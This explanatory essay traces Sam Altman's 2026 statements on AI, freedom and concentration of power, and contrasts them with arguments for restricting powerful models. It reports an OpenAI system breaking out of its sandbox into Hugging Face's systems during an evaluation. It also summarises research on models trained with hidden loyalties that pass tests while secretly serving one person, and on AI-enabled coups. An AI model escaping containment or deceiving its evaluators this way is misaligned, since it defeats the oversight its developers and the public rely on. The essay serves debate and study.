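# Sam Altman's 2026 warning that AI could bring comfort and wealth but take away freedom and privacy

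## What Altman said, and when

In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the American company OpenAI, warned that artificial intelligence could lead to a dystopia if one person or company used a very powerful system to impose its views on everyone else. Press reports that month also credited him with a more specific warning that AI would make people comfortable and rich while taking away their freedom and privacy. In this comfort-for-freedom trade, people receive health, wealth and entertainment from AI but lose their privacy and a say over their future. Altman talked about parts of this trade several times during 2026, but the sentence that combines comfort, wealth, freedom and privacy is a Polish website's summary of his views, and only some parts of it can be traced to a dated statement.

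Altman, who had been a start-up investor, helped found OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, in 2015. Its goal was artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match humans across the whole range of intellectual work. Many people then thought this close to impossible, Altman recalled in an interview published by the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网, *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录*, 2026). Superintelligence goes further and means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. OpenAI's closest competitor is Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, once worked at OpenAI. Journalists took several of Altman's 2026 remarks about freedom to be aimed at Amodei, although Altman did not name him in the passages they quoted.

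Altman gave the September warning in a post on the social network X. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reported it on the news site Axios on 14 September. "There are two ways AI progress could go very badly," Altman wrote. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways humans can no longer correct or stop. Altman called this unacceptable, described OpenAI as "unapologetically on Team Humanity" and wrote that techniques for safety and alignment need to "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities". Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The other danger is concentration of power, in which one person, company or country uses AI to gain control over others. Altman wrote that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if a person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to "impress their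 worldview onto everyone else". He described a "narrow middle path" between the two dangers, on which neither AI nor a small group of humans gains too much control.

In Altman's September post, the word "dystopian" applies to concentration of power, not to AI in general, and the warning is conditional. The Russian state news agency, РИА Новости, dropped the condition from its headline the same day. *Глава OpenAI опасается антиутопического сценария при использовании ИИ* (2026) reports that the head of OpenAI fears a dystopian scenario in the use of AI, and only the summary line mentions the person or company whose conduct would bring it about. The passages that Scribner quotes don't mention comfort, wealth or privacy. They describe a dystopia in which people have somebody else's worldview pressed on them and are offered nothing in exchange.

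### Statements from 2025

Altman had written about surveillance well before this, in "Three Observations", a February 2025 essay on his personal blog about the economics of artificial general intelligence. He warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to "control their population through mass surveillance and loss of autonomy". Tangermann highlighted the warning in *AI Likely to Increase Inequality, Sam Altman Admits*, an article for the technology site Futurism. Altman contrasted the authoritarian outcome with a future in which everyone has access to "unlimited genius" and can direct it as they like. He called it the other likely path, which makes this warning the closest of these statements to a plain forecast of lost freedom.

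Altman also promised material gains in the same essay. Fox Business' *AI will help lower prices, but could be used by authoritarian governments* covered both points in its headline, that many goods will become cheaper and that some governments may use the technology to control people. Altman was therefore already writing about both prosperity and surveillance in early 2025, but he treated them as separate consequences of the technology. The warning that the press quoted was about a familiar threat, authoritarian states, and did not present private companies as one.

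Five months later Altman spoke with the comedian Theo Von for an hour and a half on Von's podcast, *This Past Weekend*, in an episode recorded at OpenAI's headquarters. Fortune (2025) described a conversation in which human purpose seemed at risk and Altman agreed with almost all of Von's doubts but still offered a hopeful vision. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, thought it closer to therapy than to a discussion of technology. The episode summary on the podcast site Metacast, *#599* (2025), lists universal basic income and shared wealth among the subjects, and privacy and mental health among Altman's fears. This interview, too, contained the themes of the later headline. That month Altman also described a society that drifts into dependence on AI without anyone seizing power.

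The earlier statement that best helps explain Altman's 2026 warning comes from a September 2025 interview with the American commentator Tucker Carlson. Altman said that he "used to worry a lot about the concentration of power", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post, but had come to expect AI to make everybody more capable instead. OpenAI took advice from philosophers and ethicists on its written code of behaviour for its models, but Altman and the board made the final decisions, Fortune (2025) reported from the interview. Altman told Carlson that "the person you should hold accountable is me".

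A year later, Altman listed the worry he had described to Carlson in the past tense as one of two ways AI could go very badly. This is the clearest change between 2025 and 2026. He also named a different threat, moving from authoritarian governments in February 2025 to "one person or company" in the X post, a description that fits the leading AI developers, including OpenAI.

### The statements of 2026 in order

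Altman appeared on the Relentless podcast on 25 July, when American technology companies were arguing with Washington and with each other about open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, run and modify. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google were among those that signed a letter urging the government not to restrict such models. Anthropic did not sign. The Cypriot newspaper Politis covered the dispute in English with material from Business Insider. In Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*, Altman argues that humanity has suffered lasting harm whenever it gave up freedom for security, and that OpenAI's basic aim is to put the technology into the hands of citizens. The English may be a translation back from Greek, so the general meaning is more reliable than the exact wording. The remark is about giving up freedom for security and does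 not mention comfort.

On **23 August**, Altman spoke for more than an hour with David Senra, who interviews company founders on a weekly podcast. Most of the conversation was about running OpenAI, and the passages on freedom are short. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," Altman said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He then described people who are so nervous about the size of the risks that they feel a need to protect the world, and put their position in his own words: "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety."

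SiliconANGLE called this "almost certainly a thinly veiled reference" to Amodei. That is an inference, but a reasonable one, since Amodei had warned in June about the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model and favours stricter government regulation. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reported that Altman believes governments should not regulate AI, but the quotes it contains do not support that. In them, Altman complains about people who would give up liberty and does not mention governments or regulation.

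In Chinese coverage of the interview, Altman likens his rivals' plans to offering peasants health, wealth and entertainment in exchange for their autonomy. This is close to the full trade of comfort for freedom. His English wording has not been found, and neither SiliconANGLE nor TechRadar carried the passage, so its exact terms and tone are uncertain. It is clearer that Altman attributes the bargain to his rivals and brings it up to reject it.

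In the same conversation, Altman said leaders in his own industry had "not done a very good job" of explaining the benefits of AI, as Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) reported. He also said some public mistrust of rapid change was "probably a good feature of human society". He returned to his complaint about the industry in October, in much harsher language.

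On 2 September, at a G20 innovation meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". One of these models, Astra, was expected within days. These remarks were not about freedom, but they are background to his X post about extraordinarily powerful AI, which he wrote less than two weeks later.

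In **mid-September**, Altman published the X post. Around the same time, he gave an interview to Fortune and appeared at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. The press was treating Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk as opponents on liberty and safety, but according to Scribner, all three were by then calling for AI development to accelerate less quickly because they feared what it could mean for humanity.

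On **4 October**, Altman said in Politico's *Decoded* that the "world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this ...". Tangermann (2026) reported the remark under the ominous headline *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*. In a Brazilian report, *Sam Altman pede que o mundo aceite “algumas coisas ruins”*, Caparroz (2026) writes that the bad things include scams and computer break-ins, which Altman presented as accompanying a technology that will do far more good than harm.

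This is also a trade, and Altman himself proposes it, but what people give up is some of their security. The proposal is consistent with his remarks in July and August. He objects when others would give up liberty for safety, and he would accept some crime to get the benefits of AI. Someone who read only the October headline could easily think he was endorsing the trade of freedom for comfort. But scams and break-ins are a different harm from losing a say over one's future, even though some of them also expose people's private data.

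**29 October.** Altman was a guest on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The episode was titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. They had been discussing how good AI models had become at finding weaknesses in software, and Collison asked whether it had been a mistake to train them in such skills at all. Altman conceded that people might fairly ask, "who asked for this?" He said one of his "big disappointments" with the field was its failure to explain why the potential downside of AI is worth it.

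Altman then gives a "caricature" of how people feel about the industry, speaking as a sceptical member of the public and addressing AI companies as "you". This person grants that the models may someday cure cancer and make things cheaper, and that medical or legal advice is already within reach. But the companies also promise a new industrial revolution, and the speaker says the last one may not have been so good. The speaker expects to have no job and "no ability to have control, or choice, or freedom of my future", and adds that the companies describe AI as so dangerous that the world will need "a crazy surveillance state" to survive it.

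In early November, Altman described the same two dangers on *Figuring Out*, the podcast of the Indian interviewer Raj Shamani. TechRadar's *We can't get it back* reported his remarks on 5 November. In the first danger, "we intentionally or accidentally sort of cede control of the future" to far more capable systems and cannot recover it. In the second, "one person or company or country gets way too powerful". The X post, as Scribner reported it, described humans losing control of AI, which suggests an accident or a defeat, but the word "intentionally" means they may also hand over control knowingly. People who gave up their say because life under AI was pleasant would fit that description, although Altman did not give comfort as the reason in the words TechRadar quotes.

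### Where the wording about comfort and privacy comes from

On 26 September, GeekWeek, the technology section of the Polish portal Interia, published *AI zabierze nam wolność i prywatność* by Krzysztof Sulikowski. The sentence that combines all four elements is in the article's description, which states that Altman warns of a dystopia in which AI gives comfort and wealth but takes freedom and privacy. Sulikowski writes that humanity may give up its basic civil liberties without noticing, in return for a promise of prosperity and ease. One of the article's headlines calls the result a golden cage.

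Sulikowski writes that he is going back to Altman's authentic statements to check whether alarming reports about the technology companies' plans have any basis. His article therefore collects remarks by Altman rather than reporting on one speech or interview. The line about comfort and privacy is Sulikowski's own summary of those remarks and does not appear in quotation marks.

Some of that collection may be old. The introduction adds that AI will probably end the world in any case, which closely resembles Altman's 2015 joke that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but would produce great companies first. The joke still circulates without its date; TechRadar, for example, was linking to it as a "quote of the day" in August 2026. If Geekweek Interia drew on it, the article presents remarks made more than ten years apart, under very different conditions, as a single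 current vision.

The article's strongest words about privacy are in a quoted subheading above the passage on Altman. They translate roughly as "the perfect surveillance state, there will be no privacy at all." A surveillance state is a government that routinely watches most of what its people do. The quotation's English original, date and context have not been found. It cannot come from the "crazy surveillance state" passage on Cheeky Pint, because Collison published that episode more than a month after the Polish article. Without the context, it is unclear whether Altman was predicting such a state, describing a plan he opposed or imitating somebody else, all of which he did in other interviews.

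The article's case about privacy also concerns AI assistants that record a user's screen and conversations and build a digital record of a whole life. Altman has described something similar as a product he would like to have. In the Senra interview, as printed by 凤凰网, he said he was limited less by the intelligence of the latest models than by how little information they had about him. He wanted AI to have as much of that information as possible, and he imagined an agent that would take in far more of his messages and documents than he could read and then advise him on decisions. A critic may well see a threat to privacy in that, but Altman was not warning about one.

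The September sentence therefore most likely combines several sources. The idea of giving up freedom for comfort and wealth matches the comparison with peasants in the Senra interview of 23 August, a month before the Polish article appeared. The loss of privacy matches the untraced remark about surveillance and Altman's hopes for assistants that know everything about their users. However, nothing in the article confirms that Sulikowski worked from the Senra interview.

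### Prediction, rivals' plans or public fears

Coverage of the warning has conflated Altman's statements about what he thinks could happen, what his competitors' plans amount to, and what ordinary people fear. He also states his own preferences, which are separate from these.

| Date in 2026 | Setting | Substance | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Remarks reported by Politis | Giving up freedom for security has always done lasting harm | His own position |
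| 23 August | David Senra's podcast | Some people would trade "a lot of liberty for safety" | Rivals' plans |
| 23 August | David Senra's podcast, Chinese coverage | Peasants receive health, wealth and entertainment and lose their autonomy | Rivals' plans |
| 14 September (reported) | Post on X | Dystopia if one person or company imposes its worldview | Conditional prediction |
| 4 October | Politico's *Decoded* | The world should accept some bad things for the benefits | His own position |
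| 29 October | Cheeky Pint | No job, no choice and "a crazy surveillance state" | Public fears |
| 5 November (reported) | Raj Shamani's podcast | Humans cede control to AI, or one party becomes too powerful | Conditional prediction |

Altman's words give little support to reading the comfort-for-freedom trade as a prediction. The X post and the Shamani interview come closest, but both describe outcomes to avoid, give no odds or dates, and don't mention comfort. His outright forecasts in these months were usually optimistic. He told Senra that the world was about to see "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses", and that AI was giving people the means to do it. According to SiliconANGLE, he also admitted that he had been wrong to expect much faster disruption after GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and he now thought that the transition would be smoother because companies and habits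 change slowly.

Altman's description of his rivals' plans is the most likely origin of the September headline, since it is the only one of the dated statements from before 26 September that describes people being offered a good life in return for their autonomy. But Altman competes with these rivals, who would presumably say that they want to prevent catastrophes and that nobody at their companies has proposed to keep the public fed and entertained in exchange for obedience. His description shows how he understands the consequences of their approach, but it is weak evidence of what they intend.

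In the Cheeky Pint passage, Altman voices the public's fears about AI. It is the fullest English version of the trade, with cures, cheap goods and expert advice on one side and no control, no choice and constant surveillance on the other. It is also the passage most at risk of misquotation, because the words are vivid, in English and spoken by Altman himself. He says before he begins that the whole speech is a caricature, but he does not call the fears foolish. He complains that AI companies "paint this picture" themselves. In the speech, the public has heard from the industry that surviving a dangerous technology requires a surveillance state. On this point, the public's fear nearly matches Altman's account of his more cautious rivals.

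## Altman's case for spreading AI power widely

Altman has never laid out his case against concentration of power in one place. He made parts of it in interviews, in two essays on OpenAI's website and in a talk to his staff. Put together, it has five steps:

1. Advanced AI gives great power to whoever controls it.
2. Fear of misuse and of loss of control pushes society to put one model or one company in charge.
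3. Those in charge offer people material benefits in place of a say.
4. Such an arrangement is hard to reverse.
5. Access to AI and control over it should therefore be spread, on a path between rule by AI and rule by a few.

Altman's best-supported claim is that AI brings power. His claim that fear will put one company in charge rests mostly on proposals that nobody has carried out.

### Why AI would give its controllers power over other people

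In *Our principles*, an April essay on OpenAI's aims, Altman (2026) describes two possible futures. Either "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" hold power, or people hold it in a decentralised way. He does not explain in the essay how a company that sells software would gain power over people.

Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, offered an explanation in an August blog post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, which gives his own views and not the company's (Ball, 2026). Rulers, he argues, depend on the people they rule. They need soldiers and police to follow orders, officials to run the bureaucracy, and workers to produce the income that governments tax. Each group can refuse, which gives the public some bargaining power even under a bad government. If machines did the fighting and the paperwork, and the state drew its revenue from data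 centres, rulers would no longer need that cooperation.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar had already analysed the danger in more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought. They identified three mechanisms by which one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy.

One danger is that AI could replace people who might refuse orders. A coup needs soldiers who obey and officials who keep working, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. A head of state who filled the army and civil service with AI systems that followed only the leader's orders would remove this check. The leader could do this openly by presenting each step as a gain in efficiency.

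A developer could also give a system a hidden loyalty by training it to behave normally and pass its tests while secretly serving one person's interests. If armies and ministries then bought the system, that person would have agents throughout the government. AI systems that help build their successors could pass the loyalty on to later models without further human involvement.

The remaining mechanism is exclusive access. A company or government project with a large lead could keep its best systems to itself, and a few people could direct the equivalent of an enormous expert staff at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about this when AI begins to speed up AI research, because a small lead could widen quickly. OpenAI is aiming for that stage. In their essay *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist expect that AI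 may do a significant share of the company's research by March 2028 (Altman and Pachocki, 2026).

The Forethought study analyses what could happen, and its most dramatic scenarios assume machines that can replace most of an army. Economic power may shift sooner. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a March speech in which Altman said capitalism had depended on some balance of power between workers and owners. He thinks that balance changes if it is "hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI, and he said nobody knew what to do about it. At the AI Impact Summit the same year, Altman said data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do by the end of 2028, though he allowed that he might be wrong (Sharma, *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*).

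The phrase "whoever controls it" is vague because more than one party can control the same AI. OpenAI controls its models but runs them largely on other companies' machines, and the governments of the countries hosting those machines can regulate or seize them. A developer without its own data centres depends on the companies that own them, however good its model is. This makes it harder for a company to take over alone than Altman's two futures suggest, and comparatively easier for a government to do so, either alone or with a company.

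### Would fear put one company in charge?

According to Altman, people who fear that AI could escape human control will accept that somebody has to guard it, and the guardian then becomes the threat. SiliconANGLE highlighted this paradox in its report on his August interview.

Altman has reason to take the fear seriously. During an evaluation in July, an OpenAI system broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that he called the incident OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

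The best evidence that such fears produce plans for centralisation comes from a staff meeting in October. Altman told employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A Chinese account of the report, Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), gives more detail:

- An international agency would inspect the most advanced developers, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Companies would continue their research but would have to accept inspections and safety limits once a model passed a certain level of capability.
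- The leading AI laboratories would merge. Altman called this the "Demis" plan, presumably after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
- One company would get so far ahead that it could stop all the others. Altman called this the "Eliezer" plan, apparently after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about superintelligence. In The Information's headline, the winning firm "melts everyone else's GPUs".

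Altman preferred the agency and rejected the idea of a dominant company. He had told Axios in September that OpenAI did not want to be the only company, because that would be bad for global stability (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).

Altman didn't invent the idea that one organisation should control the most powerful AI, which does circulate among people who worry about safety. But he described proposals that insiders discuss, which is far from society demanding them. Amodei, the apparent target of the August remarks, favours stricter regulation, which would leave several companies in business. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that fear strengthens the case for fewer developers under closer supervision.

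Cost, as well as fear, concentrates AI. The most advanced systems need huge numbers of chips, and few companies can pay for them.

### How concentrated AI is now

In late 2026 the strongest publicly available AI models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It put Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5%, less than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mostly on Google and Amazon.

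The developers actually use a smaller share of computing power than readers might infer from these figures. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half, which left plenty for others. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity was growing faster than the world's total.

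Open-weight models, the downloadable kind that OpenAI and others asked Washington not to restrict, counter this concentration. Nearly all the major Chinese developers release their models this way. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been on average four months behind the best closed ones on a combined measure of ability, a gap similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in finding and exploiting software weaknesses, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the strongest open-weight model. Britain's state AI testing institute had similarly estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

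A lead of a few months falls short of a monopoly and counts against the idea that one company is about to leave everyone behind. But such comparisons only cover models that outsiders can test, while the danger of exclusive access depends on how far a leading laboratory's in-house models are ahead of those the public can download. OpenAI used an unreleased system to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Fortune noted in September. That lead is therefore greater than four months, but outsiders don't know by how much.

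### Comfort in place of a say

Altman offers the least support for his claim that a few controllers would keep people comfortable, which is the part of his case closest to the September headline. His comparison with peasants does not explain why the people in charge would provide that comfort.

By Ball's reasoning, rulers have paid for schools, pensions and public health partly because they needed healthy workers and willing soldiers. If AI removes the need for both, rulers lose much of their reason to be generous. A small group in full control might give people a great deal, but it could just as well give them very little, and they would have no way to force it to give more. On this view, trading freedom for comfort is one of the milder outcomes of concentrated power.

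There are two reasons to expect some generosity anyway. AI could make food, medicine and entertainment cost almost nothing to provide. A group that was still consolidating its power would also need public consent, which it could buy with such benefits. But that need would last only through the transition, so it gives people no assurance that the benefits would continue afterwards.

Altman also promises prosperity. OpenAI's principles include a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", and Altman and Pachocki want everyone to have a meaningful share of the wealth that AI creates. Unlike the bargain he rejects, this offer is supposed to give people a say. In the April essay, Altman writes that key decisions about AI must be made through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs". Without working democratic processes, people would see little difference between the two offers.

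When Altman told Shamani that "we can't get it back", he meant control lost to AI systems. In the passage that TechRadar quotes, he does not say that control lost to human rulers would also be permanent. Most of the argument that it would be comes from the Forethought study. Past dictatorships often fell when soldiers refused to fire or when the ruler's allies changed sides. AI systems loyal to one person would do neither, and a group that used its lead to disable its rivals would face no outside competitor.

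This is plausible but far from certain. Foreign governments would have strong reasons to resist, and the short lead of today's best models suggests that secrets and advantages don't last long in this industry. But the industry is competitive today, and a ruler who wanted to stay in power would begin by ending that competition. Nobody has evidence about how long an AI-based dictatorship would last, but a fair chance that it couldn't be undone is enough reason to prevent one.

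### The middle path and the remedies

Altman argues that wide use of AI builds defences, even though it also seems to make loss of control more likely because more people would be running powerful systems. Altman and Pachocki compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies developed seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. OpenAI calls its version of this iterative deployment, which means releasing increasingly capable models one at a time so that society can adjust to each before the next arrives. Altman gives software security as an example. As models get better at breaking into systems, he says, defenders should use them to repair important programs.

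Ball is more explicit than Altman about the limits of spreading power, and so describes the "narrow middle path" more precisely. He thinks a world in which any malicious person can easily harm millions has too little central control. The American founders, whom he admires, set one centre of power against another rather than scattering power as widely as possible. He would allow collective action against a small set of serious risks and keep it "as narrow and modest as possible".

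Altman's most frequent remedy is cheap access. He gave his fullest account to the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He said OpenAI would put superintelligence "in the hands of everybody", connect it to the services they use, and invest in chips and energy until it was abundant. "Then you all figure out how the world gets way better," he said. Lichtenberg reported that by March 2026 Altman wanted to sell intelligence as a utility, like water or electricity, and make it "too cheap to meter". In June, he and Pachocki promised a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth.

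Large organisations have an advantage because they can pay for lawyers, programmers and analysts. If everyone can get comparable help for almost nothing, part of that advantage disappears. Prices are falling. OpenAI considers a 40-fold annual drop in the cost of a given level of intelligence a reasonable estimate for recent years, while Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate, based on benchmark scores, is about 13-fold.

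But power depends on what others have, and cheap access to AI makes ordinary people more capable without limiting the most powerful. Last year's best model may cost almost nothing while the newest one stays expensive or unavailable, and a company with a large share of the world's chips can run far more copies than any household.

Altman has also suggested giving individuals a share of computing power. On the *All-In* podcast in 2024 he called this "universal basic compute", after universal basic income. Each person would receive a share of the computing power behind a future model and could use it, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research. In "Three Observations" a year later he mentioned a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth, an idea he acknowledged might sound strange.

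Unlike cheap access, this idea would give people ownership of a share of computing power. A company that wanted more than its own share would have to buy it from the public, so people would keep something to bargain with even if nobody needed their labour. The weakness is that somebody would still have to run the data centres and honour the shares. The shares would be worth little without a law to enforce them, and concentrated power could make that enforcement unreliable. Altman has suggested the idea without saying who would hand out the shares or how large they would be.

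The remedy in the title of Altman's Cheeky Pint episode is many AI systems instead of a single superintelligence. The technologist Ramez Naam, who does not speak for OpenAI, argues for the same thing in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026). He calls concentration of power the greatest risk and rejects many safety researchers' preference for a few tightly controlled models. He does not think frontier AI is a natural monopoly, a market whose economics lead to a single supplier, and he thinks that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access to AI.

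Having several AI systems could protect people because users could leave a provider they distrusted, one developer's model could examine another's work, and an error or hidden loyalty in one system would not affect everyone at once. These protections require the systems to be independent. Ten assistants built on the same underlying model would share its faults, and competing developers that rent computers from the same five companies could lose access to them at the same time. Distributing AI widely does not by itself address hidden loyalties, and a compromised model that everyone used would be worse than one that few people used. To counter that danger, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits of developers, strong internal security, and the sharing of powerful capabilities among several independent parties.

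### Access is not control

The most common objection to Altman's programme is that a subscription lets people use a system but leaves the provider in control of it. OpenAI can change how ChatGPT behaves, restrict what it will help with, raise the price or close an account. A household that depended on a personal AGI for its income and legal advice would depend just as much on the company.

The April principles confirm this. Altman wants to give users "very broad latitude", but he also reserves the right to change the balance and can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". There may be good reasons to do so, but OpenAI would make the decision and users would learn of it afterwards, since Altman promises to be transparent about changes but doesn't offer users a vote on them.

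Competition is Altman's best available reply. A provider that treats people badly will lose them if they can take their data and habits elsewhere, and the small gaps between leading models make switching realistic. This is a good answer for everyday uses, but it works less well if all the leading companies adopt the same restriction. It also gives people influence only as customers, which does not let them decide how fast the technology should develop or what governments may do with it. Altman recognises this problem when he calls for democratic decisions, but in the essay he names no institution that would make them.

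Releasing open-weight models addresses the objection more fully, because no company can withdraw or alter a copy that somebody has already downloaded. OpenAI released two in 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, while Anthropic had released none by August 2026. But OpenAI's most powerful models are also closed, as SiliconANGLE pointed out, and its two open ones are from the previous year. TechRadar therefore overstated the difference when it contrasted OpenAI's "liberty-based open models" with Anthropic's closed ones.

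Altman can defend this on safety grounds, since users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. That is a serious reason, but it applies to his own products the same reasoning used by the people he accuses of trading liberty for safety. He also writes that OpenAI's early nervousness about releasing the weights of GPT-2, a much weaker model, was "a misplaced worry" in retrospect. If so, he should explain how capable a model must be before the worry is justified.

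The same difficulty arises whenever OpenAI holds a finished model back for testing. Caution requires the delay, but meanwhile a few hundred people have exclusive access to the most capable system in the world. One partial solution in the Forethought study is to let several independent parties, such as different branches of government and outside auditors, use or inspect the strongest systems before the public can.

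### Safety standards and who sets them

In September 2026 Altman called for common standards among AI companies for developing, testing, monitoring and aligning their models. Fortune reported that he thought OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the system and that it follows human intentions. He also wanted the United States and China to cooperate on safety rules while they compete. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that he welcomed a federal safety framework at about the same time. The common description of him as an opponent of regulation is therefore wrong or out of date.

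A company that tests its models thoroughly loses time to one that doesn't. Common standards would remove that disadvantage by holding every developer to the same requirements. Altman and Pachocki also want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary.

This puts some central control back into a plan for spreading power. A body that can slow every developer in the world holds considerable power, and expensive tests may shut out small companies and open-weight projects that pose no threat. Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for late 2026 or early 2027. The three companies with the strongest public models would then write rules for their future competitors. They have not agreed whether the body should test models itself or leave the testing to third parties.

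The reply is that an inspector is much less dangerous than an owner. The IAEA inspects the world's reactors but does not run them. It reports violations, and member states decide what to do. A similar AI agency could inspect the few largest training projects and have no say over how ordinary people used their AI assistants, which would meet Ball's demand for narrow collective action. But an agency that only reports could not stop a determined company or country, and one with the power to stop them would itself need safeguards. Altman has not said publicly who would appoint the agency's leaders or who could overrule them.

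No such agency exists yet. According to Huxiu, Altman told his staff that he hoped to settle on a direction within a year, but that OpenAI could not give up its competitive advantage while waiting for the others to agree. His rivals can make the same argument, and as long as they all do, the companies that want a way to slow down will keep racing.

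## The case for restricting and monitoring powerful AI

Supporters of restriction argue that spreading powerful AI widely also spreads the ability to kill large numbers of people. They want developers or governments to limit who can use the most capable systems, monitor for dangerous uses, or both. Amodei, the rival whom reporters took to be Altman's target, made this case in several essays during 2026. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of the argument in 2019 and went as far as considering constant surveillance of everyone on Earth, which is much further than Amodei goes.

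### Ability and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei observes that people who could commit mass murder with a disease rarely want to. Someone able to make and release a plague has usually trained for years and has a career to lose, while someone who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. Exceptions include the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but neither it nor the other attackers Amodei mentions used an agent that spreads from person to person.

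AI could help people who want to make a biological weapon but lack the skill. Amodei worries less about models repeating facts that anyone can look up than about them guiding someone through weeks or months of laboratory work and correcting mistakes, much as technical support helps a customer with a broken computer. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Amodei thinks that without safeguards, models may soon be able to guide someone with a science degree but no training in biology through the whole process.

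A company made these measurements of its own field's products, and doubling a very small chance still leaves a small one. Amodei raises what he considers the best objection, that few violent people may want to use disease. It could infect the attacker, is hard to aim, and takes more patience than most disturbed people have. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once one becomes widely possible. But he argues that among millions of people over several years, one person with the motive would be enough.

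Amodei and Altman differ most clearly over whether wide use of AI will strengthen defence against attacks. Altman expects it will. Amodei finds that plausible for software but not for biology, because a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to a whole population. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same tools would help the attackers more in biology. Altman's best example, using AI to repair software, does not address that risk.

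Anthropic trains its models to refuse to help with biological weapons. Since mid-2025 it has also run a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers that give such help. The classifier adds close to 5% to the cost of running some models. Amodei fears that competitors will drop their classifiers to save money, which is one reason he wants legislation.

### How Anthropic released Mythos

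Developers can restrict a powerful model by releasing it only to selected users or only with monitoring. Anthropic said its Mythos model could find and exploit weaknesses in critical software. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the company limited the model to select partners and, on 9 June, released a different version without access to the cybersecurity capabilities. The same capabilities that help defenders find weaknesses also help criminals exploit them, so a limited release can give defenders time to make repairs before attackers have an equally good tool.

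The US Commerce Department then imposed its own restriction on 12 June, requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The restriction on Fable 5 was temporary, but it led British officials to assess how losing access to American models would affect Britain's economy and security, according to a Financial Times report cited in Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026).

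Within four days, a company decided which capabilities the public could use, and a government decided which countries' users could have the models at all. Both may have had good reasons, but the people affected had no say in either decision. Altman complains about this, although OpenAI also keeps finished models from the public while it tests them.

### What Amodei wants governments to do

The day after Anthropic released the limited version, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out a plan modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse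 its release.

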